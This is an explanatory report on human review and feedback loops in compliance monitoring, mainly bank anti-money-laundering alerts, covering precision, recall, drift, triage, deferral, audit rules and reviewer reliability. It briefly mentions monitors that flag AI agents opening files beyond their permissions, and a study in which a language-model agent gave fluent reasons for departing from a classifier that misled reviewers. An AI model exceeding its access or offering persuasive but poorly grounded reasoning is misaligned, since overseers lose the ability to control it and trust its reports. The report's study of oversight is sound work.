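# Human review and feedback loops in AI compliance monitoring

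## What a compliance monitor does and where its feedback goes

A compliance monitor is an automated system that checks activity against rules and flags possible breaches. Banks use monitors to check customers' payments for money laundering. Social media companies use them to check posts and images for content such as threats or offers of illegal drugs. A welfare agency may compare benefit claims with tax records and flag claimants whose declared income doesn't match. A company that lets an AI agent edit code or send emails on its own may use a monitor to flag, for example, the agent's attempts to open files it has no permission to read.

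In all four settings there is far too much activity for people to read, so the monitor flags a small part of it and a person decides what the flagged items amount to. That decision settles the case, and it can also feed back into the system, either as a training example for a model or as a reason to rewrite a rule. This creates a feedback loop, but it may not steadily improve the monitor, because people mostly review what has already been flagged and most of the feedback is therefore about those cases.

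Bank transaction monitoring is the best-documented version of the process.

### One alert, from score to decision

The simplest bank monitor is a written rule. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper of August 2026, gives the example of an alert on any cash deposit above €10,000. Such rules are easy to explain, but they usually cover one kind of behaviour at a time and flag many innocent customers. A machine-learning monitor combines many measured facts about a customer (features) into one score and raises an alert when the score exceeds a set level (the alert threshold). In the white paper's example, a customer scores 0.97, and the analyst who opens the alert also sees that 80% of the score came from the total cash paid in over three months, 15% from round amounts and 3% from cash taken out.

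Suppose the customer is a restaurant. The analyst now looks for an ordinary explanation for the activity, using what the bank knows about the business, its owners, its expected turnover and any earlier alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists three possible conclusions: the activity has a benign explanation, the customer needs continued monitoring, or the alert should become a case for deeper investigation.

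The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual US bank examiners use, gives the fullest public description of what happens in a case. (The FFIEC is the joint council of US bank regulators, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act.) An investigator researches the customer in the bank's records and outside sources, writes up the conclusions and recommends whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. A final decision maker, either one person or a committee, then decides whether to file. The recorded decision on an alert, at any stage, is called its disposition.

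A disposition is much weaker evidence of a crime than a verdict. Under the US manual, a bank does not have to confirm that a crime took place before it files a report, and the FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". Dutch banks must report when they cannot reasonably exclude money laundering or terrorist financing. A report on the restaurant would therefore mean that the bank could not explain the cash, without establishing that anyone had laundered money.

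Analysts may also record little of their reasoning for a disposition. The manual calls for banks to document why they did not file, but it now carries a notice that newer guidance, from 2021 and October 2025, takes precedence on this point. *Suspicious Activity Governance*, by the accounting firm Doeren Mayhew, describes such documentation as encouraged rather than required, with a short statement sufficient in most cases. This saves analysts a lot of writing but leaves less information for anyone who later wants to learn from the closed alerts.

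The decision also takes time. A US bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (60 if it cannot identify a suspect), but that period starts only when a review has found the activity suspicious, not when the monitor raises the alert. The manual's only time limit for the review itself is a "reasonable period of time". Any model that learns from dispositions is therefore learning from alerts that are at least some weeks old.

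### Where the decision goes

The most immediate effect is on the case. The bank files its report and may change the customer's risk rating or close the account. If the activity continues, a US bank can review it again after 90 days and file a further report within 120 days of the earlier one. Full remediation also means correcting the cause, such as an account-opening check that accepted a false description of the business. The authorities often do not tell the bank whether its suspicion was right. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, regards direct feedback from the authorities as the best sign that a report was useful. Its July 2024 *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* suggests substitutes for when that feedback is missing, such as whether the investigation uncovered a network.

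The same disposition can then serve as a label, the answer attached to a past case from which a model learns. The bank has to choose what counts as a "yes". It could be an internal escalation, a filed SAR or the closing of the account, and the Dutch Banking Association says there is no gold standard. Its earlier guide, *Models in alert and event generation* (July 2023), uses a different definition in each of two worked examples. In the first, an alert is positive if it leads to an enhanced review of the customer or a report to the authorities. In the second, it is positive if it leads the bank to reassess the customer's risk classification. Two banks with identical alerts and software could therefore train different monitors if they chose different definitions. Under any definition, labels exist only for customers whom somebody reviewed, a condition that statisticians call selective labels.

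Changing a rule usually takes more than one case. The FFIEC manual describes a bank whose filter for structuring (splitting cash into smaller deposits to stay under a reporting limit) flags only daily cash above $10,000. People who structure deposits typically stay slightly under that limit, so the filter misses them. Reviewing its alerts more carefully would not fix this. Somebody has to notice the pattern, perhaps from cases that came in by another route, and change the filter. When the pattern is a new type of laundering, Dutch banks first add it to their formal risk assessment and then build a rule or model for it.

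The model loop and the rule loop have different owners. Data scientists, typically in a team close to the business, retrain the model, and the compliance function and a separate model-risk team validate the result. In a US bank, the compliance officer or senior management generally has to approve changes to monitoring rules and thresholds, and must be able to explain why the settings suit the bank's risks.

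Whether a new rule or retraining is faster depends on what has changed. For a newly discovered scheme, a rule should come first, because anyone who can describe the scheme can supply the rule, while a model needs many confirmed examples to learn it. The Dutch Banking Association lists targeted rules among the ways to begin. When the signs of a familiar scheme change gradually, retraining is faster because it adjusts many weightings at once, whereas a committee would have to debate each threshold.

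In practice the gap may be narrower, because the association's 2023 guide also counts business rules as models and applies the same conditions to them. Banks also complain that all of this is slow. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, published in August 2025, the Wolfsberg Group says new models take "months instead of weeks" because model-risk teams, assurance teams and auditors carry out overlapping reviews. The group gives no data and is arguing for lighter oversight of its own members, but it is plausible that several teams checking one model, sometimes with contradictory recommendations, add delay.

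More fundamentally, the rule loop can change what the bank looks for, while retraining on dispositions can only make the monitor better at detecting what reviewers already treat as suspicious.

### What the bank can count and what it must estimate

As an example of the measurement problem, a hypothetical bank's monitor scores 1,000,000 customers a month, of whom 1,000 deserve investigation. It raises 10,000 alerts, of which 600 are for customers who deserve investigation.

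| Invented bank, one month | Deserve investigation | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |
| No alert | 400 | 989,600 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that deserved investigation, here 600 out of 10,000, or 6%. Recall is the share of all cases deserving investigation that the monitor flagged, here 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Precision this low is realistic. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) cites another paper's false-positive figure of above 95% for rule-based monitoring. If that figure refers to the share of alerts, precision would be below 5%.

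The bank can observe the 6% directly by counting the dispositions its analysts already record when they review alerts, though whether those dispositions can be trusted is a separate matter. It cannot observe the 60%, because that figure depends on the lower half of the table. The bank knows that 990,000 customers raised no alert, but nothing in its ordinary work separates the 400 it missed from the other 989,600.

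The obvious remedy is to investigate some customers who triggered no alert, which is called below-the-line sampling. Only about one in 2,475 of these customers deserves investigation, so a random sample of 1,000 has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing none. To expect ten finds, the bank would have to investigate about 24,750 customers, roughly two and a half times its monthly number of alerts. If it did find ten, a conventional 95% interval for recall would still run from about 45% to 76%.

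Banks can find more missed cases per review by sampling customers just below the alert threshold, where such cases are more likely. They must then extrapolate from those customers to everyone else, and the Dutch Banking Association concedes that this method relies on statistical assumptions and needs more work. Analysts also tend to review sampled cases more quickly, often without contacting the customer, so clearing a customer this way is weaker evidence than clearing one after a full investigation. The usual way to look for missed cases is to lower the threshold by about 10%, which the Wolfsberg Group considers unlikely to produce meaningful results. It would rather test entirely different models below the threshold and examine reports that began elsewhere, such as with a branch employee's suspicion, to see why the monitor missed them.

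Recall measured before a model's launch can also mislead, because a bank often tests a new model against the reports that its old system produced. The Dutch white paper mentions 95% as a possible target where good labels exist. Suppose the invented bank's new model finds 95% of the 600 cases that the old one caught, and nothing else. Its recall in the test is 95%, but it has found only 570 of the 1,000 deserving customers, so its real recall is 57%.

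### Two kinds of drift

Even accurate measurements of a monitor's performance go out of date. Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs. For example, customers may use less cash, or spend unusually during a holiday season, without any change in criminal behaviour. Concept drift is a change in which inputs indicate a breach. For example, launderers may switch from cash deposits to many small transfers, so that a pattern that used to be innocent becomes a sign of laundering. If x is the inputs and y is whether the customer deserves investigation, data drift changes P(x) and concept drift changes P(y | x). Banks often call the resulting loss of performance model drift, though the Dutch Banking Association in one place uses the term for a loss that occurs while the data remain stable, which is closer to concept drift alone.

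Data drift is easier to detect because detecting it requires no labels. A common measure is the Population Stability Index. The bank divides a feature into bands, calculates (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) for each band, and adds up the results. The index is zero if nothing has changed. If the share of customers who deposit no cash rises from 50% to 60%, and the share of the rest falls from 50% to 40%, the index is about 0.04. A high value is a reason to investigate but does not prove that anything is wrong.

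Concept drift can fail to show up in the figures the bank watches. Suppose another 400 of the invented bank's customers adopt a new laundering method that raises no alerts. The monitor still produces 10,000 alerts, of which 600 are deserved, so precision stays at 6%. The input distributions barely change, because only 400 customers in a million are behaving unusually. But there are now 1,400 deserving cases instead of 1,000, so recall has fallen from 60% to 43%.

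### When a loop counts as an improvement

A feedback loop improves monitoring if it leads the monitor to catch more real breaches with the same burden on people, or as many with less, on cases the loop did not choose. Most of that burden is reviewers' time, but some falls on the 9,400 customers whom the hypothetical bank needlessly investigates each month.

Reducing the number of alerts does not by itself meet this test. If the invented bank raises its threshold and gets 5,000 alerts, of which 450 are deserved, precision rises from 6% to 9% and the workload halves, but the bank also misses 150 more customers who deserved investigation. A bank might defend that trade-off. The monitor would have improved if the 5,000 alerts had still included all 600 deserved ones. The FFIEC manual, which US examiners use, similarly warns against tailoring the volume of alerts solely to existing staffing.

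The industry's own standard is looser. The Dutch Banking Association asks that a new system be a "net improvement" on the one it replaces, and its examples include more SARs in total or fewer false positives. The higher threshold would meet a literal reading of this standard because it produces fewer false positives. A bank could also meet it by filing more readily. The Wolfsberg Group describes banks that do this, filing "defensive" reports that protect them from their regulator but give the police little information. Both groups reject the demand that a new system reproduce every report the old one made, and the test here doesn't require it either. The test compares totals, so a monitor may miss some cases the old system caught if it finds a larger number of new ones.

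Counting breaches gives a student who lends out a bank account the same weight as a trafficking network. The Dutch white paper rightly recommends reading any recall figure together with the severity of what the monitor missed. A bank that catches fewer but much graver cases may well have improved, but a count would not show the improvement.

The requirement to include cases the monitor did not choose is the expensive one to meet. Ideally, the bank would investigate a random sample of customers regardless of their scores, at the costs worked out above. Cases from police inquiries and branch staff referrals cost less. They are not a random sample, but the monitor did not select them.

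## How flagged events are sent to reviewers or closed automatically

A monitor can produce alerts much faster than a bank can hire people to read them. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) assumes a hypothetical team in which an alert takes 20 minutes to check and an analyst has six productive hours a day. Each analyst can check 18 alerts a day, or 360 in a month of 20 working days, so the hypothetical bank needs about 28 analysts for its 10,000 monthly alerts. If it has only 14, it must leave about half of the alerts unopened or let software close them.

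### Score bands and queues

The simplest way to divide the work is to split the scores into bands. Payment-fraud teams often set two thresholds. The system approves payments that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the higher one and sends the rest to an analyst. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more payments to analysts and leaves the system to decide only those with the most extreme scores.

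Dutch banks monitor for money laundering after a payment has gone through, so a high score can't block the payment and only makes a human decision happen sooner. Nahimana and Gaba propose four bands on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.10, nobody reviews the payment. Between 0.10 and 0.60, an analyst quickly checks the account's history and counterparties. From 0.60, the analyst opens a case and looks for links to other accounts, and from 0.95, the case goes straight to the people who decide whether to report it. The score therefore also sets the escalation level at which a case starts, though an analyst who finds something in a quick check can still escalate it.

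Within a band, analysts usually do best to review alerts from the highest score down. The effective threshold is then the score at which they stop, regardless of the written setting. An alert near the bottom of the queue can wait indefinitely unless the bank limits how long alerts may stay open.

### How staffing moves the threshold

Nahimana and Gaba tested their model on SAML-D, a synthetic dataset in which about one transaction in a thousand is laundering. Their results can be used to estimate the benefit of adding reviewers. The table does this for a service with a million transactions a day, using their assumption that each analyst handles 18 alerts a day. The paper gives the staffing figure only for the first row.

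| Transactions reviewed per day | Analysts needed | Share of laundering transactions found |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 556 | 13.9% |
| 30,000 | 1,667 | 25.3% |
| 50,000 | 2,778 | 34.2% |

The first row shows the setting the paper recommends for raising alerts. Almost 90% of those alerts are correct, and a team of three can handle them, but they miss 96% of the laundering. The paper compares this workload with that of a simple set of rules, which would raise 106,600 alerts a day, more than any team could read. This comparison favors the model unfairly, because the rules also caught eight times as many laundering transactions. The last row allows a fairer comparison. When 5% of transactions are reviewed, the model finds slightly more laundering than the rules do by flagging nearly 11%, so it does improve on the rules, but by much less than the difference in workload suggests.

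A bank that sets its alert threshold by staffing alone can set it badly. The best-documented case is U.S. Bank, which was penalised by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until 2014, and it capped alerts from the six detection queries that produced the most. In 2012, the bank had 30 investigators and over $340 billion in assets. An employee wrote in internal notes that the number of alerts reviewed depended increasingly on "staffing levels".

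The bank had good evidence that the caps were too tight. Its staff regularly investigated samples of transactions from just below them, and in November 2011 they concluded that an average of 50% of those reviewed over the previous year had led to a SAR. Cases just below a well-placed threshold should be barely worth opening, so the threshold was far too high by the bank's own standard. Some employees wanted to lower it, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012.

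Another setting prevented a query from raising a new alert on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. A 2013 review of three queries found that the setting had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. The bank later re-examined parts of 2013 and 2014 and filed 1,528 reports that the various forms of suppression had delayed, covering more than $318 million of suspicious activity. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

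Capacity is still a legitimate factor in setting alert thresholds, since an alert that nobody opens is of no use. The Dutch Banking Association lists it alongside the bank's risk appetite and regulatory duties, and suggests that thresholds might change with staffing. That seems risky without a fixed upper limit on the thresholds, because raising them whenever analysts are scarce has much the same effect as U.S. Bank's caps.

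### Triage models that close alerts

A triage model is a second model that estimates the probability that each new alert from the monitor is a true hit. The bank trains it on past alerts with known outcomes. The system closes alerts that score below a chosen probability, and no analyst sees them.

Suppose the invented bank's triage model closes 5,000 of the 10,000 alerts, including 15 that deserved investigation. Analysts then receive the other 5,000, of which 585 deserve investigation. Precision rises from 6% to 11.7%, while recall falls from 60% to 58.5%. When the bank raised the monitor's threshold to reduce alerts to 5,000 in the earlier example, it lost 150 deserving cases. A triage model can do better than a higher threshold if it uses facts that the original score leaves out, such as a long and stable payment history.

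Whether monitoring has improved depends on what the bank does with the 14 analysts it no longer needs for these alerts. Letting them go would lower costs but leave 15 more cases missed. If the bank keeps them, they can investigate another 5,000 customers at the same effort per customer, which would more than make up for the missed cases if over 0.3% of those customers warrant investigation. The analysts would probably find more than 15 cases among customers just below the alert threshold, but only about two among customers picked at random from those without alerts.

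The bank also has to check whether it has lost 15 cases or 150. According to the Dutch Banking Association, staff check a random sample of the alerts that models close. A sample of 200 of the 5,000 closed alerts would miss all 15 lost cases about 54% of the time. If staff found no lost cases in that sample, the bank could be 95% confident only that it had lost no more than about 73. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 15, staff would have to check about 900 closed alerts, nearly a fifth of the work that the model saved. These figures assume that staff recognise any lost case they check.

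The association therefore asks banks to decide how much suspicious behaviour they will accept a triage model missing. It also notes that the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires meaningful human intervention in automated decisions such as refusing a customer or blocking a transaction. Closing an alert is not among its examples. A wrong closure does not harm the customer, so nobody is likely to complain, and the random check may be the only way the bank finds the mistake.

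### Learning which cases to give to whom

Score bands send a case to a person when the model's confidence is low, which is sensible only if the person is likely to do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin cancer screening model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. The model would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

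Their method, learning to defer, trains the model on the errors of the whole system. For each past case the training cost is

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (person's loss),

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides for itself. The older method, rejection learning, replaces the person's loss with a fixed charge for every case passed on. The two are equivalent if the person is equally reliable on every case. Where reliability varies, learning to defer can send people the cases they are good at. Madras and colleagues report gains in both accuracy and fairness, though they simulated the human decision-makers.

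Later work made the method sounder and then more practical. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, recount that Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that the original training objective was inconsistent, meaning that minimising it does not reliably lead to the best division of work, even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag proposed an objective that does. Their model also specialises in the cases it keeps, because training ignores its mistakes on those it passes on. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, object that when analysts are away, the model has to decide cases it never learned to handle.

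They also point out that most methods ignore workload. If one analyst is better than everyone else on every case, these methods would give that analyst all the cases. Their own system, DeCCaF, first estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert. To learn this, it needs only one analyst's past decision per alert, which is what a fraud team would normally have. A solver then looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, given how many alerts each analyst can take.

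An invented example shows why alerts have to be assigned jointly rather than one at a time. Ana has a 95% chance of being right about alert 1 and a 90% chance on alert 2. Ben has a 90% chance on alert 1 but only 60% on alert 2. Each has time for only one alert. Giving alert 1 to Ana, who is better at it, leaves alert 2 to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the two alerts raises the expected number to 1.8.

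Alves and colleagues tested the system on synthetic bank-account applications with nine simulated analysts, in six scenarios that varied the number of alerts and the relative weight of the two kinds of error. It reduced weighted errors by 8.4% on average and clearly beat a leading earlier method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment, and its estimates of who would be right were worse than chance. Each analyst and the model received roughly a tenth of the alerts, so about 90% still went to people. The experiment therefore tested whether better matching of alerts to reviewers reduces errors, and it provides little evidence of how much reviewing a bank could save.

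Two practical difficulties remain. A system like this may give the hardest alerts to the best analysts, which would lower their measured accuracy. The researchers suggest assigning everyone some alerts at random, which would give a fair comparison and fresh training data. The system also needs correct answers to learn which analysts are usually right, and these are harder to get for money laundering than for fraud. A fraud team eventually gets many of them from customers who dispute payments, but a bank seldom learns whether a SAR was justified. A system trained on the bank's final decisions instead would only learn which analysts tend to agree with the bank.

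### When old evidence no longer justifies automation

A bank can measure a model's error rate only from cases whose outcomes are known, and those cases are always somewhat old. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes letting a fraud team automate a score band only while randomly audited, sufficiently recent cases from that band support it, and leaving all other cases with analysts.

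Deng first proves that past data alone can never support a guarantee about a model's current errors. Suppose a model approves payments today whose true outcomes will arrive in a few weeks. Those payments could all be legitimate or all be fraudulent, with the same history, audits and scores today in either case. The team would see the same evidence and make the same decision, which would be completely wrong in one of the two cases. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how quickly the error rate can change. The two cases are extreme, but the argument also explains why stable inputs cannot show that a model still works, which was the difficulty with concept drift.

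The rule puts that assumption into a sum. The team may automate a band if

(upper bound on the audited error rate) + (assumed change per period × average age of the audits) ≤ (risk limit).

In a simplified version with a single test, a team audits 300 automatically approved payments and finds no fraud. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 1%. The team's limit is 2%, and it assumes that the error rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a week. If the audited cases are eight weeks old on average, the rate could now be as high as 1.8%, so automation may continue. At 12 weeks it could be 2.2%, so the payments go back to analysts. About 373 audits with no fraud would have been enough at 12 weeks, but at 20 weeks the assumed increase alone reaches 2%, so no number of audits would be enough. A single fraud among the 300 would raise the initial bound to about 1.6%, which would put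 the eight-week figure over the limit at about 2.4%.

The full procedure is stricter because it spreads the permitted chance of a mistake across many tests. Each period, it tests up to 40 possible thresholds for automatic approval and up to 40 for blocking, then automates the widest bands that pass. Every audit of a payment that the system would otherwise have handled alone counts towards the analysts' workload.

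Deng gives a record from one day of online payments. The team had 6,643 audits, on average 15 days old, which had found 85 errors. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the system could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the remaining 490 and audited another 308. This band passed only narrowly, and would have failed if the team had assumed that the error rate could rise by even 0.05 percentage points a week, half the figure in the simplified example.

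The same sensitivity appears in the results on all three main datasets.

| Dataset (length of one period) | Limit on fraud among approvals | Automated, no age allowance | Reviewed by people, no age allowance | Automated, allowance of 2.5% of the limit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments (day) | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| ULB-Worldline, card payments (hour) | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
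| Elliptic++, Bitcoin transactions (time step) | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The automation and review rates add up to more than 100% because people audit some of the automated cases. The high automation rates all depend on assuming that the error rate does not change, which switches off the part of the rule that deals with age. When the error rate was allowed to change by 10% of the limit per period, the rule authorized no automation on any of the three datasets. Automatic blocking passed only on the Bitcoin data.

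Deng ran these tests retrospectively on public datasets, with simulated audits and delays and no analysts. Average fraud among the approved cases stayed under the limit in all three, but it also did under a simpler policy that set its thresholds once, using earlier audits. On the card and Bitcoin data, the simpler policy automated more cases and needed less review. The tests therefore show fairly well how much the safeguard reduces automation and adds to review, but they don't yet show it preventing much harm.

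The assumed rate of change matters a great deal, but the historical audits were too sparse for Deng to estimate it usefully. In a separate simulation, a team that assumed half the true rate authorized unsafe automation up to 61% of the time, compared with 4% when it assumed the correct rate. Assuming one and a half times the true rate almost eliminated unsafe approvals but also blocked nearly all the safe ones. No standard value suits everyone. In a further test on synthetic bank-account applications, Deng had specified in advance that an allowance of 10% of the limit per period should return every case to people. The rule still automated 99.2% of them, because the evidence was recent and left plenty of room under the limit.

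The most useful finding for a manager may be that auditing too few or too many cases increases the work left for people. On the online payments, auditing 5% of cases left people reviewing 27.0% of all cases, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% lowered that share to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits themselves had become the main source of work. Averages can also hide periods with far more work. On the card data, people had to review every payment in at least one period in 20. A bank that had reduced its review team after automating could not handle that workload, and would be tempted to do what U.S. Bank did.

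If the rule were applied to the triage model, the bank could keep closing alerts automatically only while recent audits of closed alerts supported doing so. Each audit would have to be a full investigation.

### Agents that prepare cases

Banks are also starting to use language-model agents, which can carry out tasks such as collecting records, searching outside sources, analysing transactions and drafting a report. Most figures on their benefits come from firms with a commercial interest in them. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, a syndicated news report, cites claims by the consultancy McKinsey that agents could reduce the human effort in investigations by 30–50%, and that it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%. McKinsey also says the agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against checklists.

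The time saving is plausible, because gathering and formatting information takes up much of an investigation. But the news report does not say how many banks McKinsey observed or how it measured the time. A complete investigation report can also still contain the wrong conclusion. McKinsey says that 30–50% of a network of agents may have to be devoted to quality assurance and traceability.

If the 40% figure held for the invented bank, its 28 analysts could handle about 16,700 alerts a month instead of 10,000. The bank could then lower its threshold and look for some of the 400 cases it misses, or it could employ only 17 analysts and miss as many cases as before.

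In McKinsey's account, people still make the final decision, and the Dutch Banking Association says the same of reports to the authorities. Letting an agent close alerts by itself would be a larger step, and neither time savings nor checklist scores would justify it. The bank would need to measure the agent's error rate on closed alerts with random audits like those for a triage model. Deng's guarantee also assumes the model stays fixed while the evidence accumulates, so a bank that replaced the language model behind its agent every few months might have to start collecting that evidence again each time.

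## How reliably people review alerts

Reviewing alerts and auditing closed ones protect a bank only if the people doing the work recognise suspicious cases. If analysts at the invented bank wrongly close 30% of the 600 alerts that deserve investigation, the bank acts on only 420 of the 1,000 customers it should investigate. The monitor's recall is still 60%, but the recall of the whole process is 42%. The 30% comes from an experiment with radiologists, because comparable figures for financial-crime analysts are scarce.

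### What a reviewer sees and who checks the decision

The explanation shown beside a monitor's score is useful only if the analyst understands it. The Dutch Banking Association warns that analysts can misunderstand poorly designed features or feel overwhelmed by them. Some banks therefore group features under plain descriptions such as "abnormal cash patterns over the last three months" instead of showing a standard deviation. When analysts record a disposition, they can also report explanations they found unclear.

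To check analysts' decisions on alerts, banks have experienced analysts repeat a sample of the reviews. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), also calls for a log of every case in which a reviewer overrides an AI system, with the reasons, and for a way to overturn decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. A low override rate is hard to interpret from the log alone, because the model may nearly always be right or the analysts may have stopped checking.

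The usual procedure also guards much better against needless escalations than against wrong closures. An investigator or the final decision maker can still stop a needless escalation, but nobody looks at a closed alert again unless the quality sample includes it. With a 30% miss rate, the invented bank would have 180 wrong closures among about 9,580 closed alerts, so a sample of 200 would contain about four of them.

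### How often reviewers disagree

When most alerts are innocent, two reviewers can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about the ones that matter. Suppose two analysts review the same 10,000 alerts and each escalates 600, but only 300 of these are the same. They agree on 94% of the alerts, yet each would close half of what the other escalates. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

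κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two analysts who each escalated 6% of alerts at random would agree 88.7% of the time, so kappa here is about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Human judgements of online content often produce values in this range. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators classifying tweets reached a kappa of 0.50 for hate speech. For scams, they agreed on more than 97% of tweets, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages because scams were rare and hard to label consistently.

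Written rules help reviewers agree somewhat more. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts on Facebook, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written standards and 0.37 when they gave their own opinion. But even with written rules, reviewers agree most on the easy cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators applied the same guidelines to posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 163 posts that Bluesky had moderated and 120 borderline posts, but on none of the safe posts.

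The people in those three studies were annotating for research. There is less evidence from people who do the job, but it also shows a lot of disagreement. *Venire* (2024) describes two studies in which moderators on Reddit, a discussion site, judged earlier comments. Their judgements differed from what had happened to the comments in 28% of 246 cases in one study and 26% of 1,020 in the other. Some of these differences may come from comments that no moderator had noticed at the time, so the figures probably overstate how often moderators disagree with each other.

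Trained staff did better in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024). Researchers rechecked 500 decisions by professional policy raters and judged that at most 2% of the flagged comments were harmless, while 8% of the cleared comments might break a rule. Only the raters had seen the surrounding conversation, so they may have been right about some of that 8%. If the 8% figure is even partly right, these raters were more likely to miss a violation than to flag a harmless comment.

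There is much less evidence about banks. Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, reviewed the literature and found few studies of how anti-money-laundering staff interact with AI. An analyst usually has more information than a content moderator but applies a vaguer standard, so analysts could agree with each other more or less often than moderators do. Any bank could measure this agreement by having two analysts separately review the same few hundred alerts.

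### Deference to the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook problems the machine did not flag. An analyst might escalate an innocent customer because the risk score is 0.97, or miss a suspicious payment because the system's explanation points to something else.

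*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a team that stopped letting its model close alerts. Instead, the model labelled each alert high, medium or low risk, and investigators decided whether to close it. One investigator said in an interview that the label "influences me quite a bit". An interview can't show whether the label made decisions worse, but if investigators simply follow it, the model still effectively decides which alerts to close.

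The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In a bank, escalating an alert usually takes more writing than closing it, so an analyst under time pressure has a similar reason to accept a "low risk" label.

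Professionals may resist automation bias better than most experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks like their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and these included all four studies that found none. There are too few studies to establish that expertise protects people, but results from crowdworkers probably exaggerate the problem for bank analysts.

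Analysts whose monitor is wrong 94% of the time may also trust it too little. *Trusting the Tool* notes that frequent false alarms often lead people to disregard a system altogether. An analyst who has closed 40 alerts in a row may open the next one expecting to close it too.

Explanations don't reliably correct either tendency. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than working the case out alone. An analyst can quickly check a claim that most of a score came from cash deposits. A long narrative by a language-model agent takes more checking, and its fluency is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent sometimes departed from a fraud classifier's verdict and gave coherent reasons, but these created misplaced confidence and did not reflect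 better judgement.

That makes it important to test case-preparation agents with the analysts who will use them. *ComplLLM* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on content moderation whose design would suit this. Each participant judged whether replies in 28 conversations were toxic, under conditions that included no help, a model's prediction alone and short explanations from a language model. A bank could run a similar test on past alerts whose outcomes it knows well, comparing each analyst's decisions with and without the agent.

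### Fatigue and rare targets

Compliance specialists often blame missed cases on fatigue, but they have little direct evidence for this. Diaz and colleagues link analyst fatigue to the failures at Westpac, an Australian bank fined A$1.3 billion for over 23 million breaches, but they do not measure how analysts' error rates changed with workload. Analysts could not have reviewed 23 million cases by hand, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failures.

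A better-tested reason for misses, from research on visual search, is that people often overlook things they rarely find. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), laboratory volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

The most relevant replication, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), took place in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 test mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 experienced radiologists. They added the cases slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test set. Six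 of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the hospital, which means many of those cancers were detectable.

Two things could have changed between the clinic and the laboratory. The radiologists might have become readier to call any doubtful image a cancer, or better at telling cancers from harmless images. Psychologists measure the second with d′:

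d′ = z(share of cancers found) − z(share of healthy cases wrongly flagged),

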